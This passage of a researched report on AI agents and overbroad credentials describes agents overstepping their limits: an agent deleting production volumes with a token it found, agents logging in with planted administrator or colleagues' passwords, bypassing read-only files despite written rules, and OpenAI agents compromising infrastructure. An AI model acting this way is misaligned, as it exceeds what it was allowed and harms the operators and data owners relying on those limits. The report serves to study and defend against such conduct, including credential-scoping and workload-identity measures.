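Railway checks individual operations for OAuth tokens. In the Railway forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, the user brezzy1337 complained that a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that it must be an OAuth token without an administrator scope, and that a personal token would bypass the check. If Railway treats volumes like services, it already had a check that could have stopped the agent, but the check didn't apply to the kind of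 token the agent found.

After the incident, Railway changed how deletion works but kept the same token types. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but a direct API request deleted them immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. In August, a user in the forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* received an automated reply saying that nobody could shorten the delay. Railway still offers the account token, with a warning not to share it (*Public API*).

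The delay is a good remedy for this accident because it works whatever token the agent finds and however the agent interprets its task. It protects much less against other uses of a broad token. For example, an agent could still cause an outage by mistakenly using the API to change a service's settings or reset a database password.

Railway calls the token long-lived, but neither company has published its age or expiry date. The agent needed it for only a few seconds, so a newly issued one-hour token would have allowed the same damage. But if Crane had created the token to change a domain with a one-hour limit, it would probably have expired before the agent found it.

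Railway now directs customers to its Model Context Protocol server, which gives agents short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and leaves no token on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools means an agent cannot go rogue. Crane also objected that Railway was promoting the server to people who use agents while its API still accepted deletions without confirmation.

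PocketOS easily traced the deletion, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Fast attribution and revocation couldn't help because the agent had already finished the deletion.

### What the Drift tokens opened

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support requests. After a customer authorises the connection once, Drift holds OAuth tokens that let it read the customer's data without asking again.

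In August 2025, thieves stole these tokens and used them directly, without involving the chat agent's language model. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google security business that Salesloft hired to investigate. The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that keeping deployment secrets in GitHub had made the cloud environment only as safe as the GitHub account. Mandiant found that the thieves had searched for secrets and copied some, but CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the thieves got from GitHub to the cloud environment.

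From 8 to 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They mainly wanted more credentials, so they searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

Cloudflare (2025), which provides network services to websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. The company used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. The stolen credential also let the thieves list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, count its accounts, contacts and users, and read the text of its support cases. They first logged in on 12 August and explored for several days. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare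 searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted in when asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

The thieves got much less from the tokens for another Drift product, Drift Email, than from the Salesforce tokens, because the email tokens had a narrower reach. On 9 August, the thieves used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the tokens could open only those accounts at a company that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

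Each customer had its own tokens, unlike 1,000 containers sharing one key, but Drift stored the tokens together, so the thieves could take them together. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure includes organisations where the stolen tokens may have failed, so it isn't a count of successful thefts. At least one token failed at Okta, which sells login and access software.

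### Okta, Zscaler and a month-old token

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's Salesforce system. The token was valid, but Salesforce refused it because Okta had limited connections to approved network addresses and the attackers were connecting from elsewhere.

The security company Zscaler had no such restriction, and the thieves took customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. Its security chief explained in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that the token still worked in August because staff planned to retire it at the end of the month, after making sure that nothing depended on it. Many leaked keys stay valid because of the same caution. Revoking Zscaler's token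 in July would have prevented the theft with almost no disruption.

The same thieves attacked both companies in the same month, using tokens for the same application, so the comparison is unusually good evidence that a network restriction can contain a stolen token. The restriction might not have stopped a more determined attacker. Okta's security chief thinks the thieves ran one automated script against all the targets and didn't persist. The thieves had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from Drift's own servers might have come from an approved address.

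Such restrictions take work to set up. Okta first had to route its employees through a private network, and CyberScoop reports that configuring each supplier's addresses is manual and often laborious.

### Revoking hundreds of connections

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known export. They could do this without waiting for hundreds of customers to act, but customers then had to reconnect Drift themselves. Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August, and it told its own customers on 2 September.

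The first revocation also missed some tokens. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed the theft of the Drift Email tokens, revoked them, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Some customers had connected Drift to other services with static API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft couldn't revoke these keys, so it asked each customer to revoke and replace them at each service. OAuth tokens were therefore much easier to revoke, even though they had been just as easy to steal.

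The precautions disrupted companies that the thieves hadn't touched. Salesforce temporarily disconnected Drift and Salesloft's main sales product, although investigators found no malicious activity in the sales product's connections. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. The company also replaced credentials, shortened login sessions on its internal systems, reduced privileges and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub.

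Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside integrations every week. With a week-long credential, the thieves could still have copied its support cases in three minutes, but they would have had less time to explore first. Suppliers that hold many customers' tokens remain a problem. In October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier that connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) associates the attack with more than 200 organisations. Okta also used Gainsight, and says the same kind of restriction protected it.

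### Two earlier cases

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link for downloading image recognition models. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the link contained a token giving full control of the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files and backups of two employees' computers. The token expired on 5 October 2021, and the next day someone extended it to 2051. Wiz told Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token within two days. Wiz explains that this kind of token can't be revoked individually, so its owner must replace the account's key, which disables every other token signed with it. Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data was exposed. Its scanner had found the link earlier, but the warning had been wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed that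 fault, widened its scans to catch tokens with excessive permissions or lifetimes, and advised customers to limit the lifetime of this kind of token to an hour or less.

In 2024, Wiz tested companies that run AI models for many customers on the same machines. It uploaded its own model to Hugging Face, obtained the host machine's credentials from the metadata service, and exploited weaknesses in the cluster's setup to reach other customers' models and datasets. At SAP, a business software company, Wiz gained administrator access to a cluster and could reach customers' credentials for other clouds. SecurityWeek reports that SAP had fixed the five flaws by 15 May. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that shared AI services are especially exposed because running a customer's model means running whatever code the customer wants. Hugging Face strengthened its platform and adopted Wiz's scanning software, according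 to CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*. Two years later, OpenAI's agents got machine credentials from the metadata service through a different part of Hugging Face's system, so the repairs evidently hadn't removed that weakness everywhere.

### The cases compared

| Case | Credential | Intended use | Actual scope | Lifetime | Harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
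| PocketOS, 2026 | Railway account token | Changing web domains | Everything in the owner's account | Long; expiry not published | Production data missing for over 30 hours | Nothing in time; Railway recovered the data |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | OAuth tokens for each customer | Connecting a website chat agent | At Cloudflare, all support case text and other records | Renewable; Zscaler's outlasted its use | Thefts of customer data and credentials | Network restriction at Okta; elsewhere, revocation after the last known export |
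| Microsoft, 2023 | Signed storage link | Downloading public AI models | Full control of a storage account | Until 2051 | 38 terabytes exposed; no known misuse | Wiz's report, then revocation |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Machine credentials | Running the host machine | With setup weaknesses, other customers' models and datasets | Temporary | None known; Wiz was testing | Wiz's report, then repairs |

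Hugging Face's machine credentials expired quickly but could still be used to reach other customers' data. At Microsoft, the exposure would have ended 20 months earlier if nobody had extended the token's first expiry date. Short lifetimes helped, or would have helped, mainly where a token still worked after it was no longer needed.

These cases can't show how often broad tokens cause harm. Nobody reports an account token that sits in a file for years without incident, and Railway hasn't published how many of its customers have one. Public accounts of the known incidents are also a skewed sample. CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had disclosed being affected by the Drift thefts, out of more than 700 targets, and over half of those companies sell security products.

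The sources also have a stake in their accounts. Crane wrote while his data was still missing and had already contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. Wiz sells the kind of scanning it recommends, and Okta sells software that supports the token protections it promotes. Admissions against a company's own interest deserve more weight. Railway admitted that its token page led users to excessive access, and Microsoft admitted that it had dismissed a correct warning.

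Only the Okta and Zscaler cases allow much comparison, and even those two companies may have differed in ways that neither has described. The PocketOS case involved one agent, one task and one token, so nobody can tell whether the same model would usually have stopped at the credential error and asked for help. Testing that would require running the task many times, with tokens of different scope within the agent's reach.

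## Experiments on agents with excess permissions

An agent causes harm with a credential when it attempts something harmful and the credential lets the attempt succeed. The agent's willingness is how often it makes such attempts, which depends on its training, instructions and task. Its reach is what those attempts can achieve, which depends on credentials, network routes and software flaws. The chance of harm is roughly the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds.

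The PocketOS deletion happened once, so it isn't enough to estimate either number. Researchers have tried to measure both by running agents hundreds or thousands of times while controlling the agents' permissions, tools or instructions.

### Credentials that agents find

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's password in an ordinary table of an online shop's database. They gave agents a more limited account and tasks such as freeing disk space or adding a column. The agents ran on four small open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

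In 4,032 runs with the limited account, agents came across the password 106 times and used it 24 times. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 runs where it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In 18 of the 24 cases, the user had asked for a change to a table's structure and the database had refused it, so the agent made the change as administrator. The limits on the agent's own account worked as designed but couldn't stop it from logging in to another account with a valid password. Two of the 24 runs ended in permanent data loss.

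Kaya and colleagues made this count after seeing the results. In the task they had designed to test for the behaviour, no agent used the password in any of the 288 runs, because none found it. In 127 of those runs, agents guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the databases rejected every guess. Agents that are refused access evidently often look for stronger access, but they get it only if somebody has left a credential where they look.

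In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three leading coding models. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue each one by playing the user and writing the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to submit some code, the agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file.

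Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway, and submitted the work in the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

These rates aren't comparable with the much higher 24 in 106 that Kaya and colleagues found. Their 106 runs include only those in which the agent saw the password, while some of Lim and Neo's agents never ran a command that would have revealed the credential.

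An agent that serves many people may hold all their passwords in one memory. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested such an agent in a simulation where 99 users had accounts for email, shopping and other apps. When the agent searched a shared memory of 763 logins, it received somebody else's credential for 84.7% of the apps its tasks needed. With ordinary notes, however, agents running on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 used another person's account in at most 5% of runs.

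Next, So and colleagues made the mistake much easier by replacing the user's credential for one app with another person's and presenting it as the user's own record. Each of the seven models they tested used this credential in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. DeepSeek Flash used it in 31 runs and changed the other person's account in 10 of those, so it caused harm in about 29% of its 35 runs. The researchers acknowledge that the agents were arguably just following instructions.

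Naming each credential's owner in otherwise identical notes cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. However, each model successfully completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was accurate. A token that 1,000 containers share has no single owner to name, so a cluster would need separate tokens before it could use this safeguard.

Checking only whether an agent finished its task can miss this kind of misuse. In 29 runs, agents passed the simulation's official check while using another person's account.

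### Instructions, labels and approval

Agents also choose more authority than they need in tests without a hidden credential. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of scenarios that offer both a tool sufficient for the job and a more powerful one. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Agents did this more often after a weaker tool temporarily failed.

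In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. Labelling each tool with its privilege reduced choices of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary worked best, raising the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

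Stating what a coding agent is authorised to do can make it much less likely to go further. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products about 7,500 times on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production credentials. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised in 17.1% of cases when the request didn't spell out those limits, and in none when it did.

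How often agents exceeded their authorisation depended on the product as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs across products. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had the lowest rates, at 0.2% to 4.5% across models.

Some models break even explicit rules. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to edit a file that the system had made read-only. The three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added a written rule against bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. In one of those sessions, it called the rule a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

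OpenAI reports the largest reduction of this kind. After the July incident, it built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. It found that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when models run with ChatGPT's production system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools). In preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of that with the simpler prompts used for research models.

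OpenAI varied the agents' instructions and tooling but not their credentials, so the test measures how willing the agents were to misbehave, not what they were able to do. An agent that misbehaved despite the production prompt could still do everything its credentials and any software flaws allowed.

OpenAI hasn't published which models it tested, how many runs it did or how often agents compromised infrastructure. The risk that remains after a 100-fold reduction depends heavily on the starting rate. If 10% of agents compromised infrastructure before the reduction, 0.1% would do so afterwards, and an evaluation with 1,000 independent agents would still have a 63% chance of at least one compromise. If the starting rate were 0.1%, that chance would fall from 63% to about 1%.

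The July evaluation also ran without the production prompt and several other safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. A company that removes these safeguards for a test has to rely more on limiting what the agents can reach.

### Enforced limits

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks every tool call against a set of rules before letting it through. If a user asks for an email summary on Slack, for example, the rules can allow messages only to that user. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent works.

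Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. With Progent in place, attackers succeeded in 1.0% of attempts on AgentDojo, down from 39.9%. On a second benchmark, ASB, their success rate fell to 3.9%, compared with 70.3% without it. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A cruder defence that removed whole tools blocked fewer attacks on AgentDojo and interfered more with ordinary work.

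These attacks came from outsiders, whereas OpenAI's agents acted on their own initiative. Progent should block a forbidden call in either case, since its rules apply regardless of the agent's reason. But an agent on a research cluster often has a command shell, a single tool that can do thousands of different things, so writing good rules for it would be much harder. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete.

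Kaya and colleagues tested limits on the account itself by comparing each database's default account, usually an administrator, with a limited one based mostly on the vendor's advice. The table shows how many runs permanently lost protected data on five of the databases. Each figure is based on about 432 runs. The last two columns leave out runs that lost only a backup copy.

| Database | Any loss, default account | Any loss, limited account | Original data lost, default account | Original data lost, limited account |
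|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The limited accounts protected original data only where they blocked the commands that had been destroying it. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the limited account couldn't run. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the limited account couldn't drop or empty a table in one command, but it could still delete rows. In 6 of 36 paired runs of the disk space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, agents deleted a table's rows after the database blocked the command to empty it.

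Agents' success rate on simple control tasks fell by at most nine percentage points with the limited accounts, and none of the differences was statistically clear. On Valkey and Kafka, agents did so badly at these tasks even with full access that the study couldn't have detected a drop.

Permissions can also be too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared ways of assigning 15 permissions to tasks at an invented company. Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk. Adding a model that predicted what each task needed raised the share to 84.4%, but 21% of tasks then lacked a permission they required.

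Noyan ran no agents on these tasks, so the figures describe only what an agent could reach. The PostgreSQL results show why reducing permissions may not reduce harm by the same amount. Agents using the limited account destroyed original data just as often, even though the account lacked the most destructive commands.

Another system, MiniScope, compares the breadth of OAuth scopes and uses a cost model to choose among the remaining options, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). A task can have more than one smallest set of permissions, because two sets may each be sufficient without either containing the other.

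### From single agents to clusters

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents in a live environment email, chat and unrestricted command shells on separate virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

The study describes eleven cases in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems or failed in other ways. Some unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study also describes failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. Because the researchers picked the cases and had no comparison group with narrower permissions, the study shows what can go wrong, but not how often, or how much tighter limits would help.

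The findings about reach probably transfer best to AI clusters, because a service accepts a valid credential, such as an administrator password, whichever model presents it. The rates at which agents misused credentials transfer poorly, because Kaya and colleagues used models far weaker than those a leading company tests, and Lim and Neo simulated the results of commands.

In both the database study and ToolPrivBench, agents tended to seek more authority after a refusal or failure. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they lacked files or internet access. An engineer who narrows a token's permissions should therefore expect some agents to look for another token, and should first remove any stronger credentials the agents could find.

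### A test of sharing

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* observes that Progent, MiniScope and similar systems focus mainly on individual agents. None of the experiments described here compared matched groups of agents with shared and separate tokens. OpenAI came closer when it removed its shared credential in July, but it changed too many other things at the same time to isolate the effect.

In a controlled test, researchers could place groups of 50 agents in an isolated cluster with a package mirror and invented data. Every group would use the same model and receive the same tasks, including some that require a file another agent has. The researchers would randomly assign each group to one of four arrangements.

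| Tokens | Shared uploads allowed | Downloads only |
|---|---|---|
| One per group | Agents can leave messages; the log shows one name | No direct way to leave messages; the log shows one name |
| One per agent | Agents can leave messages; the log identifies each agent | No direct way to leave messages; the log identifies each agent |

The table shows what theory predicts for each arrangement. Separate tokens might also change the agents' willingness, since owners' names had a large effect in the experiment by So and colleagues. To measure the effect of names separately, the tokens should look alike in the main test, and an extra set of groups could receive tokens labelled with each agent's name.

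The researchers could measure reach separately by adding to each group a scripted program that always misbehaves in the same way. An engineer who didn't know which container held the program would have to find it and cut off its access. The researchers would record how long this took and how many other agents lost access to the mirror.

Researchers could also count successful actions outside each agent's permitted scope, which *CapSeal* (2026) calls the unauthorized credential use rate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Ordinary task completion is also worth measuring, because agents that share files may solve more tasks.

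The analysis would have to treat each group as one observation, because agents in the same group can influence each other. With 20 groups of 50 agents in each of the four arrangements, the test would involve 4,000 agents but provide only 20 independent results per arrangement. Similarly, Kaya and colleagues ran 432 trials for each database and account, but their tasks were so repetitive that they had only about a dozen independent units.

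A second round could test token lifetimes. Researchers would leave the first groups' tokens, some valid for an hour and others for a year, in a saved log and start new groups the next day. The one-hour tokens should have expired by then, so comparing the two kinds would show how often agents try old credentials and what they can do with the year-long ones.

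## How workloads get their own short-lived credentials

In half the groups in that test, each agent would have its own token. The issuer would have to identify each container before the container held any secret that could prove its identity. Workload identity solves this through attestation, which means checking evidence about what a workload is and where it runs.

Kubernetes has a built-in issuer of this kind. SPIRE, a separate open-source program, can cover several clusters and clouds at once. Many cloud services accept signed tokens from either and return their own temporary credentials.

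### Kubernetes tokens for a single pod

Early versions of Kubernetes gave each service account one token, which was stored in a Secret and never expired. Every pod under the account held the same token. Since version 1.21, the default has been a bound token, which Google Cloud describes as expiring, intended for a specific audience, and tied to one object, normally a pod.

Kubernetes gives the pod this token automatically. When somebody creates a pod, the API server adds a folder for the token to the pod's settings. After the scheduler picks a machine, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that starts containers on that machine, requests a token for the pod. The kubelet writes the token into the folder and replaces it before it expires, so a program in the pod only has to reread a file. The cluster issues the token based on its own record of which pod it placed on which machine. The original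 design, Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, allows a kubelet to request tokens only for pods running on its own machine.

The API server checks the pod's unique ID as well as its name, so creating a new pod with an old name doesn't make the old token valid again. Nobody can revoke an individual token, because the API server keeps no central record of issued tokens. An administrator can instead delete the pod, or delete and re-create the service account, but according to the Kubernetes project the second method disables the tokens of every pod under that account.

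Anyone who controls a machine can obtain the tokens of all the pods on it. The limit on kubelets protects pods on other machines less than it seems to, because some pods with wide permissions run on every machine. AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* lists storage drivers among the programs whose permissions extend beyond their own machine. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents logged in as a machine and requested the storage driver's tokens, presumably because a copy of the driver was running there. If so, the agents got beyond that machine even though the limit worked as designed. An operator can reduce this risk by narrowing the permissions of programs that run on every machine, and by keeping other pods with wide permissions off machines that run untrusted code.

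Upgrading a cluster doesn't remove all the old tokens. Since version 1.29, Kubernetes has disabled automatically generated old tokens after a year without use and deleted them after a second unused year. A thief who occasionally uses a stolen copy would keep the token from being disabled. The clean-up also skips tokens created by hand, and administrators can still create ones that never expire.

Machines also need credentials to download container images before any container starts, and these have often been long-lived passwords. In version 1.33, Kubernetes (2025) introduced a replacement: the kubelet uses a pod's identity to get a short-lived credential for the image store. Version 1.34 added a choice between caching that credential for each token and caching it for each service account (Kubernetes, 2025). With the second option, all the pods under a service account share a credential again.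 That does little harm if they only download the same image, but the image store can no longer link a download to a particular pod.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads and proving their names to other services. SPIRE is a program that implements it. A central SPIRE server holds the signing keys and a list of the workloads it should recognise, and a helper program runs on every machine. (Its developers call the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

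SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process on a machine rented from Amazon. A helper program on the machine first gets an identity document from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE server, which checks with Amazon that the document is genuine. The server then gives the helper an identity and a list of the workloads that may run on the machine. The helper requests a certificate for each workload on the list, the server signs them, and the helper keeps them ready.

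Next, the workload requests its identity from the helper without presenting a password. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process, then looks up facts such as the user it runs as, its executable's location on disk, and its Kubernetes namespace and service account. It compares these with entries an administrator registered in advance. An entry might give the name "package-reader" to any process in the namespace "evals" that runs as user 1001. If the process matches an entry, the helper gives it the certificate.

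This largely solves the problem of the first secret, which Fermilab had with its automated scripts. The first proof of identity comes from the cloud provider or from a security chip in the machine. A machine with neither can use a join token, a single-use secret that the administrator supplies at installation.

SPIRE can issue bearer tokens, but its certificates are harder to misuse. In every connection, the workload proves that it has the certificate's private key without sending the key, so a certificate found in an old log is useless by itself. A program that controls the container may still be able to copy the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, also points out that a load balancer or proxy often ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one. The service behind it then never receives the workload's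 certificate.

Attestation doesn't guarantee that every workload gets a different identity. If 1,000 containers run in the same namespace under the same user and service account, they all match the example entry and get the identity "package-reader". The helper on each machine appears to give all its matching containers the same certificate and key, so they share a credential again, though a short-lived one. The team can avoid this by registering a separate entry for each container, based on a property unique to that container, but it would need software to add and remove entries as containers start and stop.

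The entries also determine how many identities an attacker gets by taking over one machine. Suppose the 1,000 containers have separate entries and run on 50 machines, 20 on each. If every entry applies only to the machine where its container runs, the attacker gets 20 identities. If every entry applies to all 50 machines, the team doesn't have to update the entries whenever Kubernetes moves a container, but the helper on any machine could request all 1,000 identities.

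SPIRE can sometimes distinguish between programs inside one container. A team could run the package installer as user 1001 and the AI agent's shell as user 1002, so the helper refuses the shell's requests. This works until the agent finds a way to become user 1001 or gets the installer to do something the team didn't intend.

### Exchanging a workload's token for cloud credentials

An administrator can set up a cloud service to trust tokens issued by someone else's cluster, which is called federation. AWS has accepted signed tokens from outside issuers since 2014, and its guide describes how pods in its managed Kubernetes service use them.

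An administrator registers the cluster with AWS once, creates a role with the permissions an application needs, and specifies which service account may use the role. Pods that use that account receive a token intended for AWS. The application's AWS software sends the token to Amazon's token service, which checks it and returns temporary credentials for the role, so nobody has to put a cloud key in the container.

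In a newer version, a helper on each machine makes the exchange. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* gives an example configuration in which the pod's token lasts 24 hours, so a copy could remain usable for most of a day. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a metadata server on every machine that intercepts workloads' requests for credentials, so each pod should get the credentials of its own identity.

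Operators who use federation on AWS still need to block containers from the metadata service, because AWS warns that a container may be able to use the machine's credentials to get those of other pods on it. Pods that share the machine's network connection always have access to the metadata service. AWS also says that containers "are not a security boundary", because containers on the same machine share its operating system kernel.

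When several pods use one AWS role, an investigator may still be able to tell them apart. Mitiga, a security company, explains that each session has its own access key ID. The investigator can search AWS's logs for that ID to find the event that records the start of the session. With the newer method, that event includes details of the pod. The investigator needs both records because the log of the action itself shows only the key ID.

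### Federation with AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer federation for their services, where static API keys used to be the norm. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability on 17 June 2026. The company presents giving each workload its own identity and audit trail as an improvement on a shared key.

At both companies, an administrator specifies which issuer to trust, what details its tokens must contain, and which account a matching workload will use. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* says that exactly one rule must match and that OpenAI won't combine permissions from several. The account belongs to the customer's OpenAI organisation and is separate from the Kubernetes service account. If the rule checks only the Kubernetes service account, 1,000 pods running under it will all act as one OpenAI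 account. OpenAI recommends a dedicated account for each application or workload, but a team with 1,000 identical containers could easily take that to mean one account for all of them.

A rule can also accept workloads that its author never considered. OpenAI allows a wildcard at the end of a value, so a rule could accept every service account in a namespace, including any created later. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Kubernetes* warns that administrators who can create service accounts in a namespace may be able to give themselves access to OpenAI's services. An exact match on one service account is safer, but anyone who can start a pod under that account still gets its access.

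Replacing a static key with federation doesn't automatically narrow a workload's access. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a new token has by default the same access as an API key for the same workspace. OpenAI's tokens have all the permissions of the account behind them unless the administrator selects fewer.

Exchanging one token for another can also extend a thief's access. Anthropic's tokens last an hour by default, and administrators can choose any lifetime from a minute to a day. Anthropic also limits each token to twice the time remaining on the token it was exchanged for. If a thief copies a one-hour Kubernetes token and exchanges it after 30 minutes, the new token can last a full hour. The thief then has access until 90 minutes after Kubernetes issued the original, the longest possible with these settings. Exchanging it after 50 minutes gives a 20-minute token,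 which expires at 70 minutes. Deleting the pod wouldn't prevent the exchange, because Anthropic checks the token's signature but doesn't check with the cluster whether the pod still exists.

Workloads can keep using an old API key after a team sets up federation. Anthropic's software checks for an API key first, so if one remains in the container's settings, the software uses it without warning. The team may believe its workloads are using short-lived tokens when they are still using the old static key. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, uses federation first when it finds the settings for it. In either case, anyone with a copy of the old key can use it until the team revokes it.

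### Eighty-six seconds

An issuer can confirm that a request comes from a particular container, but usually not which code in the container made it. *Breached in 86 seconds*, by Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026), reconstructs an attack on a pod that was running an AI model in Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. A malicious software package arrived in the pod, and 86 seconds later credentials for the pod's identity had left the cluster. The attacker didn't need to escape from the container or exploit a known software flaw.

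The malicious code requested credentials from the metadata service, as the pod's legitimate software does. Sharma and Sedai say the two kinds of request look identical. The package installation didn't stand out either, because AI workloads install packages at runtime thousands of times a day. A one-hour token stolen just after it was issued would still have been valid for more than 58 minutes when it left the cluster, and the code could have kept requesting new tokens for as long as it ran.

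The post doesn't identify the victim or describe what the attacker did with the credentials, and the 86-second figure comes from one reconstruction. The post is still good evidence that an attacker can quickly take an identity's credentials without compromising the system that issues them. An AI agent with a shell is even better placed to take credentials than the malicious package, since its operator has already given it permission to run commands.

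Operators can limit the damage by giving the identity few permissions and by giving no identity to containers that don't need one. A network restriction like Okta's would stop a thief from using the token elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop code inside the pod from using it. Operators can also keep the credential outside the container, in a broker that makes requests for the agent.

Sharma and Sedai found that machines with graphics processors, which most AI training requires, often run containers with privileged access to the machine. An attacker who takes over one of these containers can often take over the machine and every identity on it. Giving workloads separate identities therefore provides much less protection when unrelated workloads share a machine. OpenAI runs each research workload in a new virtual machine, so an intruder should be able to steal only that workload's identity unless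 they escape the virtual machine.

### A token for each of the 1,000 containers

The team with 1,000 containers and one mirror token could replace the token using only Kubernetes' built-in issuer. It would create a service account called "package-reader" with no permissions in the cluster, then add a few lines to its pod template to request a token that lasts 3,600 seconds and has "package-mirror" as its audience. The team would also turn off the default token, since the agents have no reason to contact the API server. All 1,000 pods can use the same template because Kubernetes fills in the details that differ between pods.

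The table shows the main fields for one pod, following the layout in Kubernetes' documentation.

| Field | Value | Same for all 1,000 pods? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The address of the evaluation cluster | Yes |
| Audience | package-mirror | Yes |
| Subject | system:serviceaccount:evals:package-reader | Yes |
| Pod | run-0417, with its unique ID | No |
| Machine | worker-21, with its unique ID | Only for pods on that machine |
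| Issued and expires | 12:00 and 13:00 UTC | Roughly |
| Token ID | A random string, new at each renewal | No |

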